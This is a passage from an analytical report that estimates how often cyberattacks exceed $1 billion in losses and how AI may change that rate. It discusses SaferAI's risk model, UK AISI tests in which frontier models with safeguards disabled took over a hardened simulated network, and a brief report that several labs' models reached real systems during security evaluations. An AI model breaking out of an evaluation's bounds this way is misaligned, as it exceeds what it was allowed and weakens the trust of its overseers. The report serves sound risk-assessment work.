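The choice of curve most affects estimates for losses far larger than those in the data. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports a median loss of $603,000 for 2015 through 2024, a mean of $14 million and a 95th percentile of $32 million. A lognormal curve through the median and the 95th percentile implies that about one incident in 900 exceeds $1 billion. A power law that starts at the 95th percentile and uses the IMF's exponent implies about one in 270.

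Those fractions describe only incidents whose cost became public, usually through company filings or lawsuits, and those incidents are much more expensive than the rest. Multiplying the fractions by the total number of incidents would therefore overestimate how often billion-dollar losses occur. Cyentia counts about 3,000 significant incidents a quarter, or 12,000 a year, so the calculation would give 13 to 44 losses of a billion dollars or more each year.

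### Lloyd's scenarios and the one-in-200-year loss

Insurers also estimate extreme losses by calculating the cost of hypothetical attacks. *Counting the Cost* (2017), by Lloyd's and Cyence, describes hackers planting malicious code in a cloud provider's software. The code spreads to customers for a year and then crashes millions of computers at once (BetaNews, *How large would the financial losses get*). The average loss is $4.6 billion for a large event and $53 billion for an extreme one. Fortune (2017) noted that the upper bound, $121.4 billion, exceeded the $108 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina.

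Lloyd's (2023) later modeled a far more expensive scenario, in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The $3.5 trillion is an average over three versions of the attack, the mildest of which costs $2.3 trillion. Lloyd's put the expected loss at $140 billion, which implies a probability of 4 percent. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* gives the probability as about 3.3 percent, or once in 30 years.

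The $3.5 trillion is about ten times the combined cost of every event in Johansmeyer's catalogue. Part of the difference arises because the payments scenario, like the "Business Blackout" study, counts output lost for years afterward because of disrupted supply chains and weaker consumer confidence. Other scenarios are large because they have so many victims. In the "Bashe" ransomware scenario, which the University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* summarizes, 600,000 businesses lose almost $200 billion in total, or about $330,000 each, which is an ordinary loss for a ransomware victim. The hard part is infecting that many businesses within 24 hours and keeping them from recovering quickly.

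Johansmeyer argues that the historical data are too thin to give these extrapolations much credibility. Defenders of the extrapolations can reply that an event with a one-in-30 chance each year has a 40 percent chance of not happening in 27 years, so its absence since 1998 proves little. The CrowdStrike outage also showed that one supplier's update can disable millions of machines in a morning, which is roughly how the cloud scenario begins.

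A tail model helps separate the two Lloyd's scenarios. The next table starts from the broad reading's rate of 0.44 attacks a year above $1 billion and extends it to larger losses using three exponents. The last column shows the *one-in-200-year loss*, which has a 0.5 percent chance of being exceeded in any year.

| Tail exponent | Annual chance of a loss above $10 billion | Average wait for a loss above $53 billion | One-in-200-year loss |
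|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.76 | 7.4% | 46 years | $370 billion |
| 1.0 | 4.3% | 119 years | $89 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.4% | about 870 years | $20 billion |

The cloud scenario's $53 billion loss is well within the range of a heavy-tailed distribution, but the payments scenario's loss is not. Even with an exponent of 0.76, a loss above $3.5 trillion would occur about once in 1,100 years, so Lloyd's probability is about 37 times too high by this measure. Such an attack might work through channels that no past attack has used, which would make the tail model the wrong guide, but that argument needs evidence about how payments systems fail.

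Insurers' estimates of the one-in-200-year loss have generally been in the tens of billions of dollars. These estimates usually cover only what cyber policies would pay, so they don't contradict the economic losses in the table. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with the London School of Economics, believes that extreme losses across many policies "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity" (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*).

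The dispute over trillion-dollar losses has limited bearing on SB 53, because a forecaster can reject every trillion-dollar scenario and still expect a billion-dollar attack every few years. According to Johansmeyer, economists have suggested that a cyber loss becomes significant for a country at 0.2 to 2 percent of GDP. For the United States, the lower figure is about $60 billion, or 60 times the statutory threshold.

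### Inflation, missing reports and shared software

The threshold gets easier to pass each year because SB 53 doesn't adjust it for inflation. Prices have risen by about 30 percent since 2017, so an attack that cost $770 million then would cost $1 billion now. If every loss grows by 30 percent, the number above a fixed threshold grows by 22 percent with an exponent of 0.76 and by 30 percent with an exponent of 1. Counting past losses in nominal dollars therefore slightly understates today's rate.

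Missing reports have the same effect. Barbosa and colleagues point out that many countries don't require firms to disclose attacks. A billion-dollar loss is hard to hide, though, so underreporting is probably much less common at that size than among ordinary incidents. Exaggerated estimates, such as those for the early worms, raise the measured rate.

Reporting delays can create false trends. Cyentia saw incidents fall sharply at the end of 2024, but the drop disappeared when its analysts checked media reports and found more than 3,500 for the quarter. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* reported that the insurer's claim severity fell by more than 50 percent in the first half of 2025 and that large claims became about 30 percent less frequent. Better security at large companies may explain these declines, but recent claims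 are also more likely to still be open, as Verizon (2026) warns about its own data, and their final cost can change.

Cyentia found that, after adjusting for inflation, one incident in ten cost more than $6 million in 2008 and more than $28.5 million in 2024. That cutoff rose from $5 million to $27.6 million for ransomware but fell from $221 million to $7.4 million for other intrusions. These amounts are too far below $1 billion to be more than weak evidence about the threshold. Company size is more informative, since one loss in 20 exceeded $266 million among firms with more than $10 billion in revenue, compared with $9 million among firms with less than $100 million.

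Growing dependence on the same suppliers is the best reason to think the past rate is too low. Three companies controlled 70 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, and three process 97 percent of credit card transactions, according to Hinton. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) covers the 50 largest incidents with several victims. Insiders or third parties played a part in 34 of them, and those 34 account for 99 percent of the recorded losses.

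A few large suppliers may also be better at security than thousands of small firms, so concentration could make attacks rarer as well as larger. The record since 2017 has too few cases to show which effect is stronger. One sensitivity test is to count the CrowdStrike outage as an attack, even though it was an accident. That adds a fifth clear case under the broad reading and raises the annual probability from 36 to 43 percent.

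## How AI changes the number, success and size of attacks

The baseline of roughly one billion-dollar attack every three years comes from a period when attackers got little help from AI. AI could raise that rate by increasing the number of attacks, the share that succeed or the damage from each success. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI had made attacks cheaper to launch, and that the best models could break into a test network that an earlier model had failed to breach. The evidence that AI makes a single incident more expensive is much weaker.

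### SaferAI's risk equation

The most detailed public attempt to put numbers on uplift comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It published two papers in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, the method multiplies four factors:

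annual risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 200 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That is 200 successes and $200 million of damage a year. If AI raises the figures to 300 gangs, 30 attempts each, an 8 percent success rate and $1.2 million per success, there are 720 successes and $864 million of damage. The total damage is 4.3 times as high, although no factor rose by more than 60 percent.

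The researchers estimated an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step had worked. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' actions into 14 tactics, and kept only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. The five-stage attack in the earlier example succeeds about once in 400 attempts. If AI doubled the chance of success at every stage, the attack would succeed about once in 13 attempts, a 32-fold improvement. If AI doubled it at only four stages, the attack would succeed about once in 26. Modest help at many steps can therefore greatly increase the overall chance of success, but a single step that AI can't help with still limits that chance.

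### The nine scenarios

SaferAI's researchers chose nine combinations of attacker type, target type and method to model. They graded attackers from level 1, for amateurs, to level 5, for the most capable governments.

| Attack | Attackers' level | Target | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Organizations with money or valuable data | Higher (largest rise) |
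| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Same | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | 2 | Same | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | Same | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Small firms | Higher |
| Ransomware | 3 | Large firms | Lower |
| Sabotage | 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Sabotage | 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Government, defense and communications | Lower |

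The selection of the nine scenarios favored attacks that have been common in the past and excluded any in which AI was expected to make a negligible difference. A rise in seven of the nine is therefore not an estimate of how many kinds of attack AI makes worse.

### From benchmark scores to risk factors

Each factor depends on how well an AI system does on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks. The researchers considered about two dozen and chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest task it could complete.

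They then estimated the factors at three levels of AI capability. In the baseline, a model can't complete even the easiest of the selected tasks. The second level is the best AI of late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55 percent of Cybench and OpenAI's Codex completed 12.5 percent of BountyBench. At the third, which they call saturation, a model can reliably complete every task.

Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing. The largest estimated uplift from late-2025 AI, in the phishing scenario, therefore depends on benchmarks poorly suited to measuring it. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch and plan to address it.

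### Nine experts and five simulated ones

No data link benchmark scores to quantities such as the number of ransomware gangs, so the researchers relied on expert judgment. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to a *Delphi study*, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them, and nine accepted. For each factor and each level of AI ability, the nine gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Experienced forecasters led the discussion between the two rounds of estimates.

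A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, which was slow work, so the nine experts covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five invented specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers tested the simulated experts on the small-firm scenario, for which they also had human estimates. For the chances of success, the simulated estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per success, they were up to 70 percent lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, simulated estimates that are 55 percent lower for each of the three would make the total 11 times lower. The human experts did estimate a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts,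 in some cases more than ten times larger.

The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the uplift, as Murray and colleagues suggest. But agreement with nine people would not prove the simulated experts right, because the nine disagreed widely about quantities, and more so as the benchmark tasks got harder. One of them estimated a factor with AI at a third of the baseline value the researchers had supplied, apparently after overlooking that baseline.

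### The Monte Carlo step

To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's estimate of each factor. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values together. It repeated this many times, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation*, to produce a range of totals. Because each draw used only one expert's distributions, it preserved any tendency of that expert to guess high or low on every factor.

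For quantities, the average of the fitted distribution is (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline best guess for damage per successful attack is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $15 million. The average is $4 million. If an expert says that AI raises the best guess to $2.5 million but gives a range of only $1.5 million to $4 million, the model's average falls to about $2.6 million, even though the expert expects a typical attack to do more damage.

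Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. They also argued that late-2025 AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled hackers. The fall is poor evidence that AI protects large firms, since part of it comes from how the ranges were written down.

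### What the models found

Estimated risk rose again at saturation, when the AI can complete every task in the benchmark. In the scenario where attackers sabotage a large infrastructure site, the simulated experts thought that late-2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated attacks, but that a model at saturation probably could. If they are right, uplift could come in jumps that a forecast extending last year's trend would miss.

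The most important factor varied across SaferAI's nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold that number down. The researchers divided the credit among the factors by comparing the logarithms of their increases. In the example of the 200 gangs, the chance of success would get 32 percent of the credit, the number of gangs and the number of attempts 28 percent each, and the damage per success 12 percent.

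The ransomware results are the most relevant to the billion-dollar threshold, because a small firm is very unlikely to lose a billion dollars. With better AI, more attackers targeted small firms, but the number targeting large firms barely changed. For infrastructure, attackers shifted toward larger sites, but successful attacks increased less on large sites than on small ones. If that pattern held in reality, AI could greatly increase cybercrime while having a much smaller effect on the number of billion-dollar incidents.

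Murray and colleagues describe all these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them partly so that experts could identify where they disagree. Estimators can also use the list of factors to find disagreements, whatever values they assign to each factor.

### Expected yearly damage and the size of one incident

SaferAI's totals are expected damage per year, but SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident. In the example above, the $864 million a year came from 720 successful attacks that cost $1.2 million each on average. Doubling the total to $1.7 billion would not bring any single attack close to the threshold.

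Total annual damage is easy to confuse with the damage from a single attack. Murray and colleagues give an example of a claim their method could support, which is that, given a model's benchmark score, we can be 90 percent certain that "the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". California uses the same figure, but this claim could hold even in a year when no attack cost more than $5 million.

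SaferAI's range shows how unsure the experts are about average damage, so its upper end is not an estimate of damage in a very bad year. An expert who was certain that the average is $500 million a year would give no range, even if attacks caused $10 billion of damage in one year out of 20 and none in the others. The researchers say that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, that experts struggle to estimate such tails by intuition, and that a separate model of the tail would be better.

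An estimator can replace the equation's last factor, damage per success, with the chance that a success causes more than $1 billion in damage. The product is then the expected number of such attacks per year. With 720 successes a year and a chance of one in 10,000, the expected number would be about 0.07 a year.

None of the nine scenarios involves malware that spreads by itself or a poisoned software update. NotPetya spread in these ways, as would a malicious version of the CrowdStrike fault. The equation also fits such attacks poorly, because it treats each attack as having one target, while a single poisoned update can reach thousands of firms at once. Ransomware against large firms is the scenario closest to the losses at Change Healthcare, and is one of the two in which the model shows a fall.

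The papers' results for "current" AI are also out of date, because the researchers ran their final simulations in October 2025 and models have improved a great deal since. The saturation results are probably a better guide to late 2026.

### More attempts at lower cost

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24, 2026, that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses continuously, learn from failed attempts and work on many targets cheaply. This is evidence against the simulated experts' view that attempts per attacker would contribute little.

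The agency also gave reasons not to exaggerate the change. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' activity was easy to detect, although future tools might be stealthier. It said basic security measures could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

AI-assisted attacks can increase without any increase in the total number of attacks. If a country has 1,000 attacks a month and the share using AI grows from 10 to 40 percent, AI-assisted attacks quadruple and the total stays the same. Three weeks before the November statement, officials said they had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) had reported much the same in September. These reports are compatible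 with a rise in AI-assisted attacks if existing attackers have switched to AI faster than new ones have appeared. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

By mid-November, public records for 2026 contained more than 100,000 known software flaws, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4 percent.

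Although the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has at least doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers will later exploit some of the flaws that researchers have just found. However, the number of exploited flaws is a weak guide to damage. The MOVEit thieves used one flaw to steal data from more than 1,000 organizations, while hundreds of other flaws might affect one small firm each.

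AI may also be increasing the number of attackers by reducing the skill they need. *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February to run a widespread campaign, breaking into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Before AI, such an attacker might not have attempted a campaign on that scale, though the victims' poor security was as much a cause as the AI.

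### How much ransomware already involves AI

One survey suggests that AI is already part of most ransomware attacks. The security company Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported that criminals had used AI in attacks on 84 percent of the surveyed victims. 44 percent said attackers had exploited the victim's own AI systems.

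The 84 percent figure measures the use of AI, not the uplift from it. If gangs use AI to polish emails that would have worked anyway, AI adds nothing to the damage. Victims also have limited means of knowing whether a gang used AI to write its messages or code, and Semperis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against such attacks.

If the survey is right that most ransomware attacks involve AI, the next billion-dollar ransomware attack probably will too, even if AI has no effect on how often such attacks occur. The press will then describe it as a billion-dollar AI attack, but whether it counts under SB 53 would depend on what the model contributed and how closely humans supervised it.

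### The UK's December 2026 network test

The best recent evidence on the chance of success comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the target part of the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, an AI model had for the first time completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

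*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, so there is little doubt that the model can usually succeed under the test's conditions. The typical run was also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

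The conditions made the task easier than a real attack in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- A setup error gave the models better access to the inside of the network than AISI had intended.
- One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the most recent updates.

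The simulated network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organizations now depend on cloud services. That difference could make a real network harder or easier to attack. Real networks also have many old and forgotten systems, which the simulated one lacked.

AISI noted that the models might have done better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide. It did not measure how much the models help a human attacker, which an estimate of uplift requires. An estimator can't simply put a success rate of nearly 100 percent into SaferAI's equation, because nobody knows how often a human team would have succeeded on the same network in the same time, or how often the models would succeed against a network that people were monitoring.

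The test does show that the cost of running a model is no longer much of an obstacle. At $168 each, the 400 break-ins in the earlier example would cost the attacker about $67,000 and cause $1.6 billion of damage. Finding suitable targets, getting past the model's safeguards and avoiding detection are likely to be much harder than paying for the computing.

Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also found that AI is industrializing attacks and shortening the time before attackers exploit a flaw. This makes attacks more likely to succeed because defenders have less time to install a fix. The NCSC's annual report found that even hackers linked to governments were already often exploiting flaws for which victims had not installed an available fix in time.

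GAO describes a second 2026 case, from June, in which someone used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine it. The case is evidence of an effort to improve the chance of success, but it doesn't show how much the chance improved. GAO's experts also pointed out that no widely accepted criteria exist for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defense, so results from different testers are hard to combine.

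### Damage per attack

In AISI's test, models had to gain administrative control of part of a network, but they did not have to steal anything valuable, stop a business from operating or spread to other firms. The test therefore provides evidence about break-ins but not about the losses that follow, which can range from almost nothing to more than $1 billion for a victim.

AI could plausibly increase the damage from an attack by helping the attacker reach more victims before defenders notice, find the systems a company most depends on, or interfere with recovery. GAO concluded that AI has let attackers magnify the "reach and impact" of traditional cyberattacks, but it gives no loss figures for its two cases from 2026.

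Attackers' aims may limit AI's effect. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Ransomware gangs, for example, would still gain little from a regional blackout. But better tools can cause larger accidents, as NotPetya did when it spread far beyond Ukraine. They could also enable destructive attacks by people who already had the motive but lacked the skill.

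The NCSC also considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase usually means a probability of 80 to 90 percent. The forecast covers only whether such an attack happens, and most attacks of this kind cost far less than $1 billion. The ransomware attack that led to the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, for example, probably had a total cost below the threshold even under the broad reading.

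For now, the tail exponent measured on older losses is a reasonable default for the size of AI-enabled attacks. Anyone who assumes that AI makes the tail heavier should name the mechanism, such as one AI model attacking many firms through a shared supplier, and estimate its effect separately.

### No AI-enabled attack priced near $1 billion

No published estimate appears to put the damage from an AI-enabled attack near $1 billion. The reported cases mostly involve stolen passwords, old flaws and modest targets. If each victim lost $83,000, the median in Verizon's claims data, a campaign would need about 12,000 victims to reach $1 billion.

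Some of the year's best-known cases involved no criminal. Martin reported that, over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Such incidents come closest to what SB 53 describes as a model acting without human oversight, but none is known to have caused a large loss.

The absence of a billion-dollar case is weak evidence that AI adds little. If AI doubled the baseline rate of 0.33 attacks a year starting in September 2026, when the NCSC began to see its rise, it would add an average of 0.08 attacks over the next three months, with a 92 percent chance of adding none. Even if AI multiplied the rate by ten, the chance of adding none would be 48 percent.

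Estimating losses also takes time. The Cyber Monitoring Centre took about seven weeks to estimate the cost of the attack on JLR, and the first figure for NotPetya was less than a tenth of the one now commonly used. An attack from autumn 2026 could have cost more than anyone has yet reported. Investigators may never learn whether the attackers used AI, or may learn only after the losses have been published without mentioning it.

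### What defenders gain

Defenders use the same AI models, and their gains could offset some or all of the uplift to attackers. If AI doubles the number of attempts and better defenses halve the chance that each one succeeds, the number of successful attacks doesn't change. SaferAI's risk models leave out defenders' gains because the researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders would.

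Much of the surge in recorded flaws comes from people who intend to fix them. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The British government tested advanced AI on its own networks in a four-week trial, then extended the trial to live systems, where the AI found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. The NCSC is setting up a £70 million center to look for flaws across the economy, and the government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks.

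Martin reported that the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage". Defenders own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behavior, while an attacker has to work all of this out from outside.

The most direct reply comes from Dave Chismon, the same agency's chief technology officer for architecture, who argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term. An attacker loses little if an unsupervised agent crashes a victim's system, but a hospital that lets an agent change its network unsupervised could cause the outage it was trying to prevent. One policy option GAO lists is to require human authorization for consequential actions by AI security tools, which would make defense safer but slower.

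GAO also found other obstacles, including cost, a shortage of people with AI skills, poor data and difficulty fitting new tools into old systems. The tools can also create new weaknesses. A fix doesn't protect a firm until the firm installs it, so firms that are slow to update may become more exposed as publicly known flaws accumulate.

Chismon's short-term view is compatible with the agency's longer-term optimism. The short-term view is more relevant to a forecast covering the next year, and it suggests that defensive AI will reduce the uplift but not eliminate it. NCSC evidently did not expect defenders to relax after AISI's test. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in advanced AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

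Safeguards on the models are another form of defense. SaferAI assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to a model's abilities, and Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor for the chance that they get it. If safeguards stopped 60 percent of attackers from using a model, that factor would be 0.4. But the NCSC found that attackers were relying on cheap open models, which have no provider to refuse a request, and on illegal resellers of access to commercial models. Safeguards on the leading models may therefore delay uplift until open models catch up, which is still valuable if defenders use the time to fix flaws.

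### What insurance prices can show

Cyber insurance prices have fallen since their peak around 2022, while AI models have gained the ability to hack. Insurers lose money if they underestimate attacks, so falling prices could be a sign that they expect little uplift from AI. The drop in large claims that Allianz reported for early 2025 also suggests little uplift.

Cyber insurance prices are weak evidence about the risk of billion-dollar attacks, because such attacks account for a small part of what insurers expect to pay. Suppose insurers collect $15 billion a year in cyber premiums, and an attack above the threshold costs them $500 million on average. At 0.33 attacks a year, they would expect to pay about $165 million a year, or 1.1 percent of premiums. If AI doubled the rate of attacks, insurers would need to raise prices by only about another 1.1 percent, and ordinary competition could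 easily mask a change that small. If the average were $3 billion per attack, about what NotPetya cost insurers, the increase would be 6.6 percent. But most of NotPetya's cost fell on property policies, so it would not have affected cyber prices.

Cyber insurance prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to risk. When cyber insurance is profitable, more insurers enter the market and compete for customers. Insurers can protect themselves from a catastrophe with policy limits, exclusions and reinsurance, so a low price may reflect how little of a catastrophic loss they would bear. Most policies last a year, so insurers can wait for losses to rise before they charge more.

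Falling insurance prices are better evidence about ordinary attacks. Insurers have cut prices year after year, which would have been hard if AI had already doubled the cost of everyday ransomware and fraud claims. But the models that solved AISI's hardest test are too new to have affected most of the claims on which current prices are based.

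## Calculating how much AI would have to add

Most cyberattacks cost far less than $1 billion, so AI can push losses over the threshold only by making an attack much larger or by making large attacks more common. Simple arithmetic shows how much larger or more common the attacks would have to be.

### From one ordinary attack to $1 billion

Hinton reported that half of large companies' insurance claims exceed about $283,000 and the top 2.5 percent exceed $22 million. A $22 million loss would have to grow about 45-fold to reach $1 billion, or a single incident would have to cost 46 victims that much each. At $283,000 each, it would take about 3,500 victims.

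The figure of 3,500 is too high for a random group of large companies, because a few of them would lose far more than the median. If claims follow a lognormal curve through the two figures, the average claim is about $3.3 million, and about 300 victims would be enough to reach $1 billion. But part of each claim covers expenses that SB 53 may not count, such as legal costs. With the usual mix of claims, at most about 54 percent of the total counts under the narrow reading and 76 percent under the middle reading.

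| Loss per victim | Victims needed if the whole claim counts | Middle reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $22 million (top 2.5 percent) | 46 | 60 | 85 |
| $3.3 million (estimated average) | 300 | 390 | 560 |
| $283,000 (median) | 3,534 | 4,650 | 6,544 |

Making one attack 45 times worse is the harder route. A company that loses $22 million in a five-day stoppage would need a stoppage of more than seven months to lose $1 billion at the same daily rate. Faster malware doesn't add much damage either. Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that a company may have to stop work once 10 percent of its systems are infected, so infecting the other 90 percent may add much less damage. This route is realistic only for attacks on very large companies or on suppliers that many others depend on, such as Change Healthcare.

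AI makes it easier to reach many victims. The median run in the British network test cost $168, and at that price an attacker could make 6,000 attempts for about $1 million in computing. That would produce the 300 victims if one attempt in 20 succeeded against real, monitored networks, though this success rate is a guess. But a court might treat them as 300 separate incidents unless one continuous run or one shared cause connected them.

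A worm, which is malware that spreads by itself, avoids both the cost per victim and most of the doubt about grouping. Halstead and Righetti, of the research group GovAI, think the main obstacle to building a destructive worm is getting what they call an "elite exploit", which is attack code that works on widely used software, needs no click from the user and gives the attacker extensive control of the machine. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. If AI could write such exploits, attackers wouldn't have to wait for another leak.

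Several things would still limit the damage. An exploit works only on machines that run the flawed software, and Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry. Modern security tools also look for suspicious behavior, such as one computer scanning a whole network, so they can sometimes stop new malware.

Patching can close a flaw only after somebody has found it and written a fix. When attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, owners had patched 80 percent of servers within ten days of the fix and more than 92 percent within 23 days. AI can probably speed up writing a fix more than installing it. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect new models to increase the risk of worms for between two weeks and three months, with an unclear effect after that.

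Backups that survive an attack can shorten an outage from weeks to days. Maersk recovered a vital copy of its network directory from a machine at an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before NotPetya could wipe it. An AI system that searched for backups and destroyed them first would make repairs slower and more expensive. In the most severe of Lloyd's "Bashe" ransomware scenarios, the malware also deletes backups, yet the loss per company is almost the same as in the milder scenarios. This suggests the scenarios understate the effect of losing backups.

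The wish to be paid may be the strongest limit on criminal gangs. A gang that locks thousands of firms at once has to negotiate with them while police forces worldwide look for it, and WannaCry earned less than $100,000 in its first days. Halstead and Righetti doubt that gangs would choose a worm over targeted attacks. But individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when it was easier. If AI gave such people the necessary skill again, the wish to be paid would not limit them, and the less skilled ones might do more damage than they intended.

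### Multiplying the baseline rate

A second calculation starts from how often billion-dollar attacks already happen. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attacks by f and the damage from each by s. If losses follow a power law with tail exponent a, then:

new exceedance rate = old exceedance rate × f × s^a

The last term comes from the shape of the tail. If AI doubles the damage from every attack, those that would have cost more than $500 million now cost more than $1 billion. Under a power law, losses above $500 million are 2^a times as frequent as losses above $1 billion.

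Under the broad reading, the four clear cases since 2017 give a 36 percent chance of at least one such attack in a year. With an exponent of 1, doubling both the number of attacks and the damage each one does multiplies the rate by four, to 1.78 a year, and raises the chance to 83 percent.

| Reading | Rate without AI | Chance without AI | Both doubled, a = 0.76 | Both doubled, a = 1 | Both doubled, a = 1.5 |
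|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrow | 0.11 | 11% | 31% | 36% | 47% |
| Middle | 0.33 | 28% | 68% | 74% | 85% |
| Broad | 0.44 | 36% | 78% | 83% | 92% |

A modest rise in damage per attack causes a larger proportional increase in billion-dollar attacks when the tail is thinner (has a higher exponent), because many more attacks fall just short of $1 billion than exceed it. A thin tail still produces fewer losses of $50 billion or $100 billion.

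The record gives some support for using the formula this way. Starting from the middle reading's rate, doubling the damage alone would produce 0.56 attacks a year above $1 billion if the exponent is 0.76, or 0.67 if it is 1. Verisk's list implies that there have been about 0.6 events a year of at least $500 million, which are the ones that doubling would raise to $1 billion or more. The two counts cover different years, so the close agreement is partly luck.

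Under the middle reading, AI would not have to add very much to raise the annual chance from 28 to 50 percent, because the baseline is already high. The rate of attacks above the threshold would have to be about 2.1 times as high, which AI could achieve by making attacks 2.1 times as common. If AI increased only the damage per attack, each attack would have to be 2.6 times as costly with an exponent of 0.76, but only 1.6 times as costly with an exponent of 1.5.

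The baseline is also very uncertain. Quadrupling the lowest and highest rates that fit the record under the middle reading gives annual chances of 24 and 98 percent. Better evidence about AI would not narrow that range, because the range comes entirely from the small number of past attacks.

The value of f should measure only the growth in attacks that could plausibly reach $1 billion. If AI mainly increases ransomware against small firms, as SaferAI's simulated experts expected, f could be close to 1 even if the total number of attacks quadruples.

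Even a correct rate would include many attacks that fall outside SB 53. Under the middle reading, the quadrupled rate is 1.33 attacks a year. If a frontier model contributed materially to 60 percent of those attacks, and a quarter of that 60 percent ran without meaningful human oversight, the rate of qualifying attacks would be 0.2 a year. The annual chance of at least one would then be 18 percent instead of 74 percent. The 60 percent and the one-quarter share are both guesses, and they affect the result as much as any estimate of AI's abilities.

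### Published forecasts

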